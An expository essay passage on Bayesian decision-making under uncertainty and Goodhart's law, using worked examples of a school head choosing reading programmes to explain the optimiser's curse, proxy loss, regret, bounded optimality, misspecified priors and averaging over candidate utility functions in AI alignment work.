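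Calibration therefore gives only a limited guarantee that φ is a good rule. Checking it can show that a distribution is faulty, but not that it is ideal. Calibration also depends on experience, so it offers little protection at extreme scores that a chooser has rarely seen.

### Realizability

Bayesian methods often need a further assumption to guarantee good results, such as *realizability*, which means that the prior gives some weight to the truth. If it doesn't, updating may never settle. Suppose a programme helps half of all schools, but the head considers only two hypotheses, that it helps nine schools in ten or one in ten. If she gives them equal weight at first, she will be 99 per cent sure of the first when successes outnumber failures by two, and 99 per cent sure of the second when failures outnumber successes by two. In a long enough series of schools, the lead will keep switching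 between successes and failures, so she will keep moving from near certainty of one false hypothesis to near certainty of the other.

Demski and Garrabrant explain what a Bayesian is still guaranteed without realizability. A forecaster's surprise at an event can be measured as the base-two logarithm of one over the probability she gave it. If a Bayesian gives a hypothesis a prior weight of 1/1,000, her total surprise over a series of any length will be at most about 10 more than that of someone who believed the hypothesis from the start. This holds even if all her hypotheses are false. But the guarantee covers only her predictions of what she observes, so a head who sees scores and never true values could predict the scores well and still misjudge the programmes.

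Realizability is also much weaker than having the right distribution, because the truth may have very little weight. Even a large weight doesn't ensure that a utility function influences the choice. If the true function has a probability of 40 per cent, a plan worth 0 by that function and 10 by its rivals has an expected value of 6, which beats a compromise worth 5 by all of them. Demski first estimated roughly that a utility function needs a weight above one half to be sure of any influence. A commenter objected that this holds only if value is roughly proportional to resources. If losing something essential would be disastrous by the true function, the disaster counts heavily in the average and the compromise may win. Demski agreed that some further assumption was needed, but wasn't sure that it should concern resources. He suggested instead that hypotheses learned from the same data will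 largely agree, which makes it harder to fail one completely while satisfying the others, though he doubted that this was enough.

### Two experts with the same data

Suppose two experts who have read the same records advise the head on a programme that either adds 10 months or does nothing. One expert compares the programme with others of its type, of which one in five worked. The other compares it with others from its publisher, of which one in twenty worked. Neither comparison is obviously better. As before, each independent trial shows a large rise for 80 per cent of programmes that work and 20 per cent of those that don't.

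| Trials so far, all with a large rise | Optimist's expected months | Sceptic's expected months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 7.7 |

The head's present scheme adds 3 months. After one trial, the optimist would adopt the programme and the sceptic would not. Keeping the present scheme has an expected value 2 months lower than adopting the programme under the optimist's distribution, but 1.3 months higher under the sceptic's.

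Philosophers dispute whether one of them must be making a mistake. *Impermissive Bayesianism* (Meacham 2013) defines *Evidential Uniqueness* as the thesis that any body of evidence permits only one state of belief. Some cases seem to support this thesis. Let "grue" describe things that are green and observed before 2020, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed before 2020 fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", yet it would be absurd to expect the rest to be blue. Other cases count against the thesis. For example, a newly created mind with no evidence has no obvious reason to prefer one particular probability that several thousand chickens are nearby.

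Meacham thinks such cases don't settle the dispute. The emerald case counts against the view that any coherent prior is acceptable, but not against the view that several are. Likewise, principles that tie beliefs to known chances exclude some priors but leave a broad range. *Plausible Permissivism* defends the view that rational people may differ on the same evidence. It argues that the usual reasons for favouring uniqueness, such as the hope of consensus or a dislike of arbitrary influences on belief, rest on a misunderstanding or assume what they are meant to prove.

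A principle of indifference, under which people spread their belief evenly when they have no reason to favour any possibility, may not single out one prior, because there are many ways to spread belief evenly. In a standard example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Spreading belief evenly over the length of the side gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is at most half a foot. Spreading it evenly over the area of a face gives 1/4, and over the volume 1/8. Similarly, if the head knows only that the standard deviation of a trial's error is between 0 and 2, the probability that it is below 1 is 1/2 if she spreads belief evenly over standard deviations and 1/4 if she does so over variances.

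More evidence can lead the experts to agree. After two large rises, they both recommend adopting the programme. But Parisien, a surgeon writing about disagreement among clinicians, points out that the theorems about such agreement assume that shared evidence keeps growing without end, whereas a surgeon has one patient, must decide now and cannot undo the operation.

Even unlimited evidence may be the wrong kind for choosing between two belief distributions. Suppose scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2. One expert thinks that true values and errors each have variance 1, and the other thinks that true values have variance 1.75 and errors 0.25. Both predict the same distribution of scores, so no number of scores will show which expert is right. But for a programme that scores 2, the first expects a true value of 1.0 and the second expects 1.75.

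A weaker form of the benchmark can still be used despite this disagreement. Meacham divides Evidential Uniqueness into two claims, that each agent has only one permissible prior and that the same priors are permissible for everyone. A benchmark for one chooser requires only the first claim. If the first claim is also false, a rule's shortfall is relative to a particular prior. However, some verdicts hold under both experts' distributions. For example, adopting the programme only when a trial shows no large rise is a bad rule under either one.

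### Whose knowledge counts

An education authority might use software that recommends the programme with the highest posterior mean. Given the scores and error variances of F, N and D, the software recommends F. But suppose an official knows that the schools in F's trial had seen the test in advance, so F's score is no evidence of its value. Under her distribution, the expected values of F, N and D are 0, 0.6 and 0.5. Recommending F therefore has a shortfall of 0.6 under her distribution, but none under the software's.

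The camp team's definition refers to what the agent knows, but the team's best guess was that the prior should capture what the *designer* knows, especially about where the proxy might stop tracking true value. An extreme example of such knowledge was a moral rule, such as a ban on killing people. Which standard applies depends on what is being judged. The software reasoned correctly from the information it had, so its own distribution is the right one for judging its inference, while the official's is the right one for deciding whether the authority should rely on the software.

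Using her distribution fairly means comparing the software with the best rule she could have given it. She could have told it to ignore F's score, so the 0.6 measures a failure to pass on what she knew. The comparison is harder if her knowledge is implicit, as when an experienced official distrusts a trial but can't say why.

### When there is no single true utility function

All this assumes that the beliefs are about a true value that exists. Demski doubts that people's preferences amount to a utility function. If they don't, he says, it is unclear how to even ask how well a system is doing. A commenter answered that he defines the desired utility function as whatever a certain procedure constructs from observations and stated assumptions, so the right answer is among the hypotheses by definition. This makes the optimality claim meaningful, but only relative to the procedure's assumptions.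 Demski said he would rather have a theory that did not need the truth to be among the hypotheses, partly because humans don't exactly have a utility function.

Neth shows that some criticisms of proxies require much weaker assumptions than the existence of a unique utility function. He uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which value depends on several features of the world, resources are limited, and the proxy omits some features. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources spent on those features could have raised the proxy instead.

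Suppose a school has 20 hours a week to divide between reading and music, and the proxy counts only reading. Let the true value be the square root of the reading hours plus the square root of the music hours. The best division is 10 hours each, worth 6.3, while the proxy maximiser spends all 20 on reading, for a value of 4.5. Neth gives three conditions under which maximising the proxy is bad, and they require different amounts of agreement about value:

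- *Minimal Balance* holds if every best outcome keeps some omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then fails to achieve the best outcome. This requires only a fact about which outcomes are best.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible outcome that minimises it is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are. This requires only a ranking of outcomes, which may be incomplete.
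- *Compactness* is a technical condition under which the harm has no limit if the omitted features can fall far enough. It requires a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit, and it rules out any function with a lower limit.

The school satisfies Minimal Balance whatever hours it starts with. If it now spends 10 hours on each subject, it also satisfies Actual Balance. If it now spends only 4 hours on reading and 1 on music, the present value is 3, so even the proxy maximiser increases it.

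Neth's model leaves out uncertainty, though he notes that one can add it by replacing each feature with its expected value. The results still hold, but the true utility function can then no longer depend on whether the features rise and fall together. The benchmark rule has to average over uncertain outcomes, so a ranking alone is not enough. Squaring every value in the school example leaves the ranking unchanged, but it can reverse a choice between a safe timetable and a gamble. A head with only a ranking can know that abolishing music would be a mistake, but the benchmark does not determine whether she should choose the safe timetable or the gamble.

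## How far a method falls short, and of what

A head who doesn't know the ideal distribution φ can't calculate her own shortfall, because it is an average under φ. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing situations in which they decide how the true values and scores arise. They then know φ exactly and can compare any rule with the benchmark.

### Measuring a shortfall

For programmes F, N and D, an investigator could proceed as follows:

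1. Draw true values for F and N from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then add errors with variances of 0.25 and 9 to get their scores. D keeps its known value of 0.5.
2. Calculate the posterior means from the scores and note the benchmark action.
3. Give the same scores to the rival rule and note its choice.
4. Subtract the true value of the rival's choice from the true value of the benchmark action, and average the difference over many repetitions.

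Proxy maximisation and the benchmark lead to the same choice about six times in ten. The benchmark averages 0.67 and proxy maximisation 0.53, a shortfall of 0.14. The earlier figure of 0.6 was for one set of scores, in which the programme with the noisiest trial happened to score very high.

The investigator needs many repetitions because luck affects every comparison. With scores of 1.5 for F and 6 for N, the difference between their true values averages 0.6 but has a standard deviation of about 1.05. Averaging 25 such differences would give a standard error of 0.21, and averaging 500 would give 0.05. She can remove most of this noise by averaging the differences between posterior means instead, since she has already calculated those means to find the benchmark action.

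Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, made this kind of comparison for neural networks with memory. They trained the networks on many short tasks drawn from known distributions, then compared them with exact Bayes-optimal agents. Ten kinds of task involved prediction. The other four were *two-armed bandits*, in which an agent chooses 20 times between two options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it picks. The best choice depends on what the agent will learn from it as well as on the immediate reward. For these tasks, the team found the optimal policy with *Gittins indices*, which take both into account when rating each option.

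For the bandits, Mikulik and colleagues averaged the difference in total reward between the networks and the optimal agents over 500 episodes. Comparing actions would have been misleading, because two optimal agents can choose differently. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. But the team tested them on the training distributions and chose tasks simple enough to solve exactly. They note that in harder tasks a network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may fail to find it.

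Some experiments have a known generating process but no prior. In *TextBandit* (2025), a language model chooses repeatedly among two to five options with fixed success rates, and learns only whether each choice earned a token. The two-option version has rates of 65 and 30 per cent. Because the experimenters fixed these rates instead of drawing them from a distribution, the set-up alone doesn't determine a benchmark action. They can still compare the model with someone who always picks the better option. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) makes this comparison for similar tasks and adds up the differences to get a total called *regret*.

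Regret is a demanding standard. On the first choice between two options that look alike, nobody can do better than guess. Half of all guesses pick the option with the lower rate, so the average regret is half the gap between the two rates, or 17.5 percentage points. A benchmark chooser whose prior treats the options alike has the same average regret, even though her shortfall is zero.

### Missing information and misused information

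The best action in hindsight is the one that someone who knew every true value would choose. The table compares it with the other choices, first for the head's actual scores and then on average over all the scores she might have received.

| Choice | Expected true value, given the head's scores | Average over all possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best action in hindsight | 1.39 | 0.86 |
| Benchmark action | 1.20 | 0.67 |
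| Highest proxy value | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Best choice without seeing any scores | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Status quo | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Given the head's scores, the proxy maximiser is 0.79 below the clairvoyant. About 0.19 of this gap comes from missing information, since even the best use of the scores leaves the head that far behind. The other 0.60 comes from misusing the information she has. In general, for any rule d,

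regret of d = regret of the benchmark rule + shortfall of d,

where each term is an average under φ. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves the same identity for agents that make a series of choices. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the regret of the best possible policy the *minimum Bayesian regret*. It doesn't depend on which algorithm anyone uses, so it measures how hard the problem is.

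The benchmark's own regret is the same whichever rule one compares with it, so average regret and shortfall always rank rules in the same order. The shortfall is more useful for deciding whether to change the rule, because a large regret might come entirely from missing information. But regret needs no prior if one considers each possible environment separately. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people who take this approach look for the policy that minimises the largest regret across environments. That policy may differ from the one that does best on average.

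The *value of perfect information* is the difference between what a clairvoyant expects to gain and what the chooser expects to gain. For example, without a trial, the head keeps the scheme that adds 3 months rather than adopting the programme with a one-in-five chance of adding 10. A clairvoyant would adopt the programme only when it works and average 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 months. Perfect information is therefore worth 1.4 months to the head, and she shouldn't give up more than that for any study. The trial is worth 0.64 months, a little under half as much.

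Good news can make further information more valuable. If the trial shows a large rise, the head expects 5 months from adopting the programme, while a clairvoyant would average 6.5. Perfect information is then worth 1.5 months, slightly more than before the trial, because she would adopt a programme that has an even chance of doing nothing, in which case a clairvoyant would keep the present scheme and its 3 months. If the trial shows no large rise, perfect information is worth only 0.4 months.

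### Choosing blind, or changing nothing

Comparing a method with the best uninformed choice shows how much the method gains from the scores. Before seeing them, the head expects F and N to be worth 0 each, so she would choose D. On average over all possible scores, the benchmark chooser gains 0.17 from them. The proxy maximiser gains only 0.03, so she loses more than four fifths of the possible gain. If collecting the scores reduced the value of the outcome by 0.1, the benchmark chooser should still collect them, but the proxy maximiser would do better to keep the default.

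In this example, the status quo is also the best uninformed choice, but the two can differ. If the school's present teaching were worth −0.5, an uninformed head would switch to F or N. Comparing a method with the status quo is the right test when the only alternative to using the method is to leave things alone. It is a poor test of how well the method works, because almost any method will beat the present teaching if that teaching is very bad.

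### The best program for the machine

The benchmark assumes that calculation uses no time or other resources. Real choosers need time to calculate, and may find the best action too late to take it. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), give the example of a chess program that searches every line of play to the end. It would find the best move if it could finish, but it would lose on time long before then.

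I. J. Good had suggested maximising expected utility with the cost of deliberation included. The difficulty is that deciding which calculations to make is itself a calculation, and it may be harder than the original one. Russell and Subramanian therefore compare whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is *bounded-optimal* if it has the highest expected value of all the programs that a given machine can run:

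l* = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that machine M can run.

Here **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability, and V includes any harm from delay. The standard depends on these probabilities, so if the designer gets them wrong, she can choose the wrong program.

In one example, a machine has three procedures for choosing an action, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and recommend actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. If the machine must act within 6 seconds, the best program runs the 5-second procedure, for an expected value of 0.5. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the first 10 seconds, and the machine gets nothing unless a procedure has finished by then, the highest expected value it can achieve is 0.25, for example by running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one.

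Suppose the ideal action is worth 1, the deadline is 6 seconds, and a careless programmer has installed only the 2-second procedure. Her program scores 0.2, which is 0.8 below the benchmark. A better program on the same machine would recover 0.3 of this. She can't reduce the remaining 0.5 without a faster machine or a better procedure. On a machine twice as fast, the 7-second procedure would finish in 3.5 seconds, so the bounded-optimal program would score 0.7.

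Finding the best program is hard too. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million programs, and Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which is best for chess. For their simpler machines, they can calculate a limit on how far a program falls short of the best one without knowing the best one. Suppose a designer learns procedures from experience, each within ε of the best procedure with the same running time, and her estimates of their quality are off by at most ε′. The program that looks best to her then falls at most ε + 2ε′ below the bounded optimum. The estimation error counts twice because she may overrate the program she picks and underrate a better one. If ε is 0.05 and ε′ is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.09.

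They also suggest measuring the gap in hardware. A program is *asymptotically* bounded-optimal if it does at least as well as any rival when given a machine faster by some fixed factor. From the three procedures above, they construct a program that matches the best one for a random deadline if its machine is four times as fast. This is useful to an engineer who can buy a faster computer but can't find a better program.

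### Ideal and actual proxy loss

The same distinction between the best possible result and the status quo appears in Neth's example of happiness and beauty, where the true value is x + y and the proxy is happiness, x, alone. Neither happiness nor beauty can fall below 0, and limited resources mean that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each additional unit of happiness or beauty takes twice as many resources as the one before, so the true value is highest when the two are balanced. Its maximum is about 6.64, with happiness and beauty each at about 3.32. The proxy maximiser reduces beauty to 0 and raises happiness to about 4.25, so the true value is also about 4.25.

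Neth measures the damage in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the true value of the best feasible state minus that of the state the proxy maximiser reaches. *Actual proxy loss* is the true value of the starting state minus that of the state the proxy maximiser reaches.

| Starting state | Value at the start | Value after maximising the proxy | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
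| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |

From the first starting state, maximising the proxy makes the world worse. From the second, it makes the world slightly better, though still far from the best.

The true value can rise above its final level along the way. Suppose the proxy maximiser starts at (2, 2) and uses up all the spare resources before sacrificing any beauty. Happiness rises to 4 while beauty stays at 2, so the true value rises from 4 to 6. The proxy maximiser then gives up all 2 units of beauty for the last quarter of a unit of happiness. If it started at (3, 3) instead, the true value would first rise to about 6.58 and then fall, passing 6 again at (4, 2). Neth's results concern only where the process ends. He makes no assumption about its route or speed, so the results don't show when to stop.

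His Minimal Balance condition, which concerns the best states, guarantees a positive ideal loss. It holds here because the best state has beauty at 3.32, well above its minimum. His Actual Balance condition, which concerns the starting state, guarantees a positive actual loss. The best state without beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but fails at (2, 2).

Neth supports Minimal Balance with an analogy to bargaining. If the features were people dividing a fixed stock of resources, a fair bargain would rarely give nothing to all the people the proxy ignores. For Actual Balance, he suggests that the present world is already somewhat well-rounded. This seems plausible for a working school, but less so for one that has neglected both reading and music.

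*The reverse Goodhart problem*, an online post, separates the same two questions. It is close to a tautology that maximising a proxy achieves less than maximising the true value, but maximising a proxy need not make the true value fall. For any true value V and proxy U, another possible goal is 2U − V, which exceeds U exactly when V falls short of it. In Neth's example this goal would be x − y, and maximising happiness alone would maximise it. Commenters objected that this goal was built from the proxy, whereas people start with a goal and then look for a proxy. That is a good reason to expect reverse cases to be rare, but it doesn't make them impossible. The post also gives a more natural example, in which someone wants the highest average welfare and uses the welfare of the worst-off as a proxy.

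### What a proxy maximiser should pay to learn the truth

Neth uses ideal loss to decide when to replace a proxy. Finding and maximising the true value function is worth doing whenever it means giving up no more value than the ideal loss, which is 2.40 in the example.

This assumes that the alternative is to maximise the proxy. If the model has no uncertainty, the best state is the one somebody with full knowledge would choose. Suppose instead that the chooser thinks there is an even chance that beauty matters, so that the true value is x + y if it does and x if it doesn't. She should then maximise the expected true value, x + y/2, which gives x ≈ 3.74 and y ≈ 2.74.

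| Chooser | Value if beauty matters | Value if it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant | 6.64 | 4.25 | 5.45 |
| Benchmark chooser | 6.47 | 3.74 | 5.11 |
| Proxy maximiser | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

On average, the proxy maximiser achieves 1.20 less true value than the clairvoyant. Of this loss, 0.34 comes from not knowing whether beauty matters, and 0.86 comes from acting as if it certainly doesn't. Learning the truth is therefore worth up to 1.20 to her, but no more than 0.34 to the benchmark chooser. A large ideal loss may mean that someone needs a better measure of value, or that she should make better use of what she already knows.

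### How bad can it get?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when maximising an incomplete proxy leads to arbitrarily bad results. One of its examples is a system that recommends content. The true value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can total at most 100. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement only, because the other two are harder to measure. If no attribute can fall below 0, the highest possible true value is 20, with each attribute at 5. Maximising the proxy gives about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for the other two, so the true value is about 14.1.

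Their general result depends on whether, for every level of true value, the affordable states at or above that level form a *compact* set. A set of states is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't extend without end in any direction. Affordability here depends only on resources, not on any minimum for each feature. They prove that these sets are all compact exactly when, for every incomplete proxy, the final true value can be as low as one likes, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough.

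Neth's happiness and beauty example satisfies the condition. Neither feature can exceed about 4.32, so neither can fall very far while their sum stays above a given level. If the minimum for beauty were −10 instead of 0, the proxy maximiser would reduce beauty to −10 and raise happiness only from 4.25 to 4.32, so the true value would fall to −5.68. With a minimum of −100, it would fall to about −96.

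The condition fails in another of Neth's examples, where the true value is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x + y can be at most 5. Moving a unit from x to y always increases the true value by 1, so lowering x in this way never makes things worse. The proxy maximiser therefore reaches the best feasible state, whatever the minimum for x.

Neth argues that compactness is too weak to explain why proxies fail. Compactness holds in the happiness and beauty example whatever the starting state, yet from (2, 2) the proxy maximiser improves the world, because beauty cannot fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state explicitly that the minimum must be low enough, so this isn't an error in their theorem. But they also write that the robot's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit" whichever attributes the proxy includes, which doesn't follow if the minimums are fixed at moderate levels.

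He also argues that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every true value function with a lower limit. Suppose the true value is 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks all states as x + y does, so the proxy maximiser still ends up below the starting point at (3, 3). But every feasible state has a value above 0, however negative its beauty, so compactness fails. Both balance conditions still hold at (3, 3), since they depend only on how the states rank.

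On the new scale, the ideal loss falls from 2.40 to about 0.013 and the actual loss from 1.75 to about 0.012. A ranking is enough to show that the proxy maximiser has made things worse, but not to decide whether avoiding the damage is worth a given sacrifice.

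## Maximising expected value with estimated beliefs

Nobody who chooses a real reading programme has φ. The head has an estimated belief distribution, φ̃, and the obvious way to use it is to treat it as if it were φ. This is *naive expected-utility maximisation*:

ã = argmax E_φ̃[ V(a) | Obs ], over all a in A.

Let f̃(u, a) be the expected true value of action a under φ̃, given the scores u. It equals the ideal figure, f(u, a), plus an error, just as the proxy U equals V plus an error, so f̃ is itself a proxy. A chooser who takes the action with the highest f̃ tends to take one that she has overrated, so Goodhart's law can apply to f̃ as well as to U.

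Suppose the head is right about everything except the variance of N's error, which she thinks is 1 instead of 9. She expects 6/2 = 3.0 from N and 1.2 from F, so she takes N and gets 0.6 on average. Her expected disappointment is 2.4, compared with 5.4 for a head who believes the raw scores. But both heads take N, so they have the same shortfall of 0.6.

Her estimate for N is 6 divided by one plus what she believes the variance to be. It falls below F's 1.2 when she believes the variance is above 4, so any such belief leads to the right choice, however far it is from the true variance. The last column of the table averages over all the scores she might have received.

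| Believed variance of N's error | Expected value of N | Choice | Shortfall with these scores | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | N | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 1.5 | N | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1.0 | F | 0 | 0.01 |
| 9 (correct) | 0.6 | F | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.06 | F | 0 | 0.01 |

Errors matter only when they change the choice. Trusting N's trial too much is worse here than trusting it too little, because N's score should get a weight of only a tenth and the head loses almost nothing by ignoring it. But if she ignored F's score instead, her average shortfall would be 0.16.

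### Beliefs about beliefs

A head who doubts her figure for the variance can put a probability distribution on the variance too. Suppose she thinks that 1 and 9 are equally likely. A score of 6 is about 600 times as likely if the variance is 9 as if it is 1, so after seeing that score she is 99.8 per cent sure that the variance is 9. She expects about 0.6 from N and takes F. Even if she had started 99 per cent sure that the variance was 1, she would expect only 0.94 from N and still take F.

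The AI Safety Camp team doubted that further levels of this kind help. A distribution over candidate distributions averages to a single distribution, so maximising expected value under it is still maximising a proxy, and Goodhart's law applies again at the higher level. The team also argued that φ already contains everything the chooser knows, and that φ̃ is her best attempt at φ. If averaging over guesses about φ improves on φ̃, she must have constructed φ̃ poorly.

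The example supports the claim about the regress. The head's even odds on 1 and 9 are themselves a guess, and a worse guess would not have prevented her mistake. If she had considered only variances of 1 and 2, she would have expected at least 2.0 from N and taken it. But the remark about doing a poor job is less damaging than it sounds. The head who was certain of a variance of 1 had done a poor job, and the extra level let the surprising score correct her. Extra levels are useful as long as they bring in knowledge or evidence that she had left out, but after that they only rearrange her guesses.

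### What a small error guarantees

Suppose that every estimated expected value is within ε of the ideal one. Leaving out the scores u, which are the same throughout,

f(a*) ≤ f̃(a*) + ε ≤ f̃(ã) + ε ≤ f(ã) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle step holds because ã has the highest estimate. The shortfall is therefore at most 2ε. It reaches 2ε only if the chooser underrates the best action by ε and overrates her own choice by ε. In the head's case ε is 2.4, so the bound is 4.8, far above the actual shortfall of 0.6. Errors shared by all the actions cancel out. If one action leads the rest by more than 2ε on her estimates, it must be the benchmark action.

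This ε has to cover every action on the list, so the guarantee weakens as the list grows. If the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest overestimate averages about 0.085 among three actions and 0.2 among thirty.

A limit on ε can come from how close φ̃ is to φ. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. If all true values lie within a range of width B, then

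ε ≤ B × (total variation distance between the posteriors).

The two posteriors differ only in that share of the probability, and moving it from one end of the range to the other changes the average by at most B times its size. For example, suppose a programme adds either 10 months or nothing, and the probability that it works is 50 per cent under φ and 25 per cent under φ̃. The distance is 0.25, and the average is 5 months under φ but 2.5 under φ̃, an error of 2.5 months. A head who relies on φ̃ and whose present scheme adds 3 months will keep that scheme. Under φ, this falls 2 months short of the programme's average, which is within the guarantee of 5.

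The guarantee is weaker if the belief distributions are known to be close only before the evidence arrives. The same argument, applied to complete rules for choosing instead of single actions, shows that the average shortfall is at most 2B times the distance between the two original distributions. But the shortfall after a rare observation can be much larger than the average. Suppose φ gives a 1 per cent chance that N's error variance is 9 and otherwise puts it at 1, while φ̃ puts it at 1 with certainty. The two distributions differ by at most 0.01. After a score of 6, however, the probability that the variance is 9 is about 86 per cent under φ and still zero under φ̃.

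Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved a limit on how much someone can lose by starting from a wrong prior when she makes H choices and learns as she goes. Their main case is *Thompson sampling*, where at each step she draws one possible set of true values from her posterior and takes the action that is best in that draw. If her prior is at distance δ from the right one, she loses at most 2H²δB in total compared with using the same method with the right prior, where B is the most one choice can be worth. H is squared because a longer series gives a wrong prior more chances to change what she does and also puts more value at stake. With ten choices and a distance of 0.001, the limit is 0.2B out of a possible 10B. With a distance of 0.05, it is the full 10B, so it guarantees nothing. They also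 showed that for the worst priors nobody can improve the limit by more than a constant factor.

These results cover methods whose choices change gradually with the posterior. If a method always takes a particular action when there is any chance that it is best, a slight change in the prior can completely change the method's choices. An exact maximiser can also switch suddenly, but only between actions that she rates almost equally. The argument about complete rules still applies to her, and shows that her shortfall over the whole series is at most 2HBδ if each choice is worth between 0 and B.

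Without a limit on V, the shortfall can be arbitrarily large even when φ̃ is close to φ. Suppose a programme is worth exactly 2 under φ̃, and φ is the same except for a one-in-a-million chance that the programme loses 10 million. The distance between the distributions is one in a million, but the programme's expected value under φ is −8. A head who chooses it over the default, worth 0.5, falls short by 8.5. A larger possible loss would increase the shortfall without changing the distance. Instead of limiting V, Simchowitz and colleagues require its tails to be at least as thin as a normal distribution's. This replaces the range B with a term that depends on the standard deviation and grows very slowly as δ shrinks.

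### Where the prior comes from

Correcting for the optimiser's curse requires a prior on true values, and one reader of Muehlhauser's post could not see which prior to use. If the head made up the variance of 1 that she assigns to true values, a critic can say that she made up the correction too. *Against strong bayesianism* objects more broadly to treating Bayesianism as an ideal of rationality that should shape how people think about less capable agents.

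How much this matters depends on whether other reasonable priors would change the choice. With the prior mean held at 0, F has the highest posterior mean for any prior variance between 0.125 and about 2.67. The default is best at lower variances and N at higher ones. A head who is confident only that the variance is between 0.25 and 2 can therefore choose F without settling on a figure. If her plausible range ran from 1 to 5, the critic would be right that the prior determined the choice.

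If the head declines to state a prior and picks the programme with the highest score, she makes the same choice as if she had applied the correction with unlimited prior variance. She is therefore acting as if programmes a thousand times better than any she has seen were entirely plausible. That prior is as much an invention as the others, and it is harder to defend.

A chooser who faces many similar tasks can estimate the prior instead. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated tasks with six options and ten choices each, where some options tended to be good or bad together. After 5,000 tasks spent exploring, a learner that estimated both the average values and these correlations did about as well as one with the right prior. A learner that estimated only the averages stopped improving at a much lower level of performance. A single school won't try thousands of programmes, but a national authority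 could pool the records of many schools.

Records also allow a check that does not depend on the prior being right. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees about actual results that calibrated predictions of a yes-or-no outcome give to anyone who acts on them, whatever their aims. Their average result matches what they expect ("no surprises"), and no other way of acting on the predictions alone would give them a better average result ("no regrets").

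Real predictions are never perfectly calibrated, and the natural measure of the resulting loss is the most that any user could gain by reinterpreting them. No finite record is enough to estimate this gain if the reinterpretation can take any form. Gopalan and colleagues show that estimation becomes feasible if the reinterpretation must keep the predictions in the same order. Such a correction could lower the head's inflated estimate for N until the default looked better, but it could never rank F above N. To do that, she would need separate records for new and familiar programmes.

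### Averaging over goals that are all wrong

Uncertainty about the goal is harder to correct than uncertainty about a trial, because there may never be any record of true values. Demski opens *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* with an objection about this kind of uncertainty. If maximising a slightly wrong utility function is dangerous, it is unclear why maximising a weighted average of several such functions should be safe, since the average is also slightly wrong. The average may be closer to the truth, and so withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski regards that as a difference of degree.

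Armstrong's fullest answer came two years later, in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He accepts that Goodhart's law always returns if the average leaves out a variable that matters. It also returns if a variable is in the wrong category, such as a necessary one listed as merely desirable. Errors in the numbers do much less harm. Suppose that 10 of 100 variables are necessary, meaning that everything else is worthless if any of the 10 falls below zero, but nobody knows which 10. Letting any one of the 100 fall below zero then reduces the expected value by a tenth. A designer who thinks that 20 are necessary will estimate the loss at a fifth. Either way, her system protects all 100 unless it can gain a great deal by giving one up. If she wrongly treats them all as merely desirable, it will trade some away for small gains elsewhere and may destroy all the value.

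This answers Demski on wrong weights but not on omissions, and nobody can be sure that a list of human values is complete. Armstrong, the commenter who would define the right utility function by a procedure, added that the set of candidates must be large enough for its designers to be confident they have missed nothing. Another commenter suggested a weaker requirement, that the set contain some function that would veto every plan the true function would veto. But averaging doesn't give any function a veto, since a function with a weight of 0.01 that rates a plan at 0 instead of 1 lowers the plan's expected value by only 0.01.

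Demski's objection about weights concerns the case where the true function is in the set but has a weight below one half. In this example, every function ranges from 0 to 1.

| Plan | True function (weight 0.4) | Second function (0.3) | Third function (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the true function | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sacrifice it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Compromise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

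If only the first two plans are available, the chooser sacrifices the true function, although it is the most likely of the three. Whether this is a mistake depends on where the weights came from. If 0.4 is the weight under φ, sacrificing the true function is the benchmark action, and the bad result is due to luck. If φ instead gives the true function a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.15 each, serving it has an expected value of 0.7 and sacrificing it has an expected value of 0.3, so the shortfall is 0.4.

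In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong gives a reason to expect this kind of error. Methods for learning goals tend to favour simple functions, but the true function is probably complicated, so it will usually get too little weight. He says this is probably the most important problem to solve in the area.

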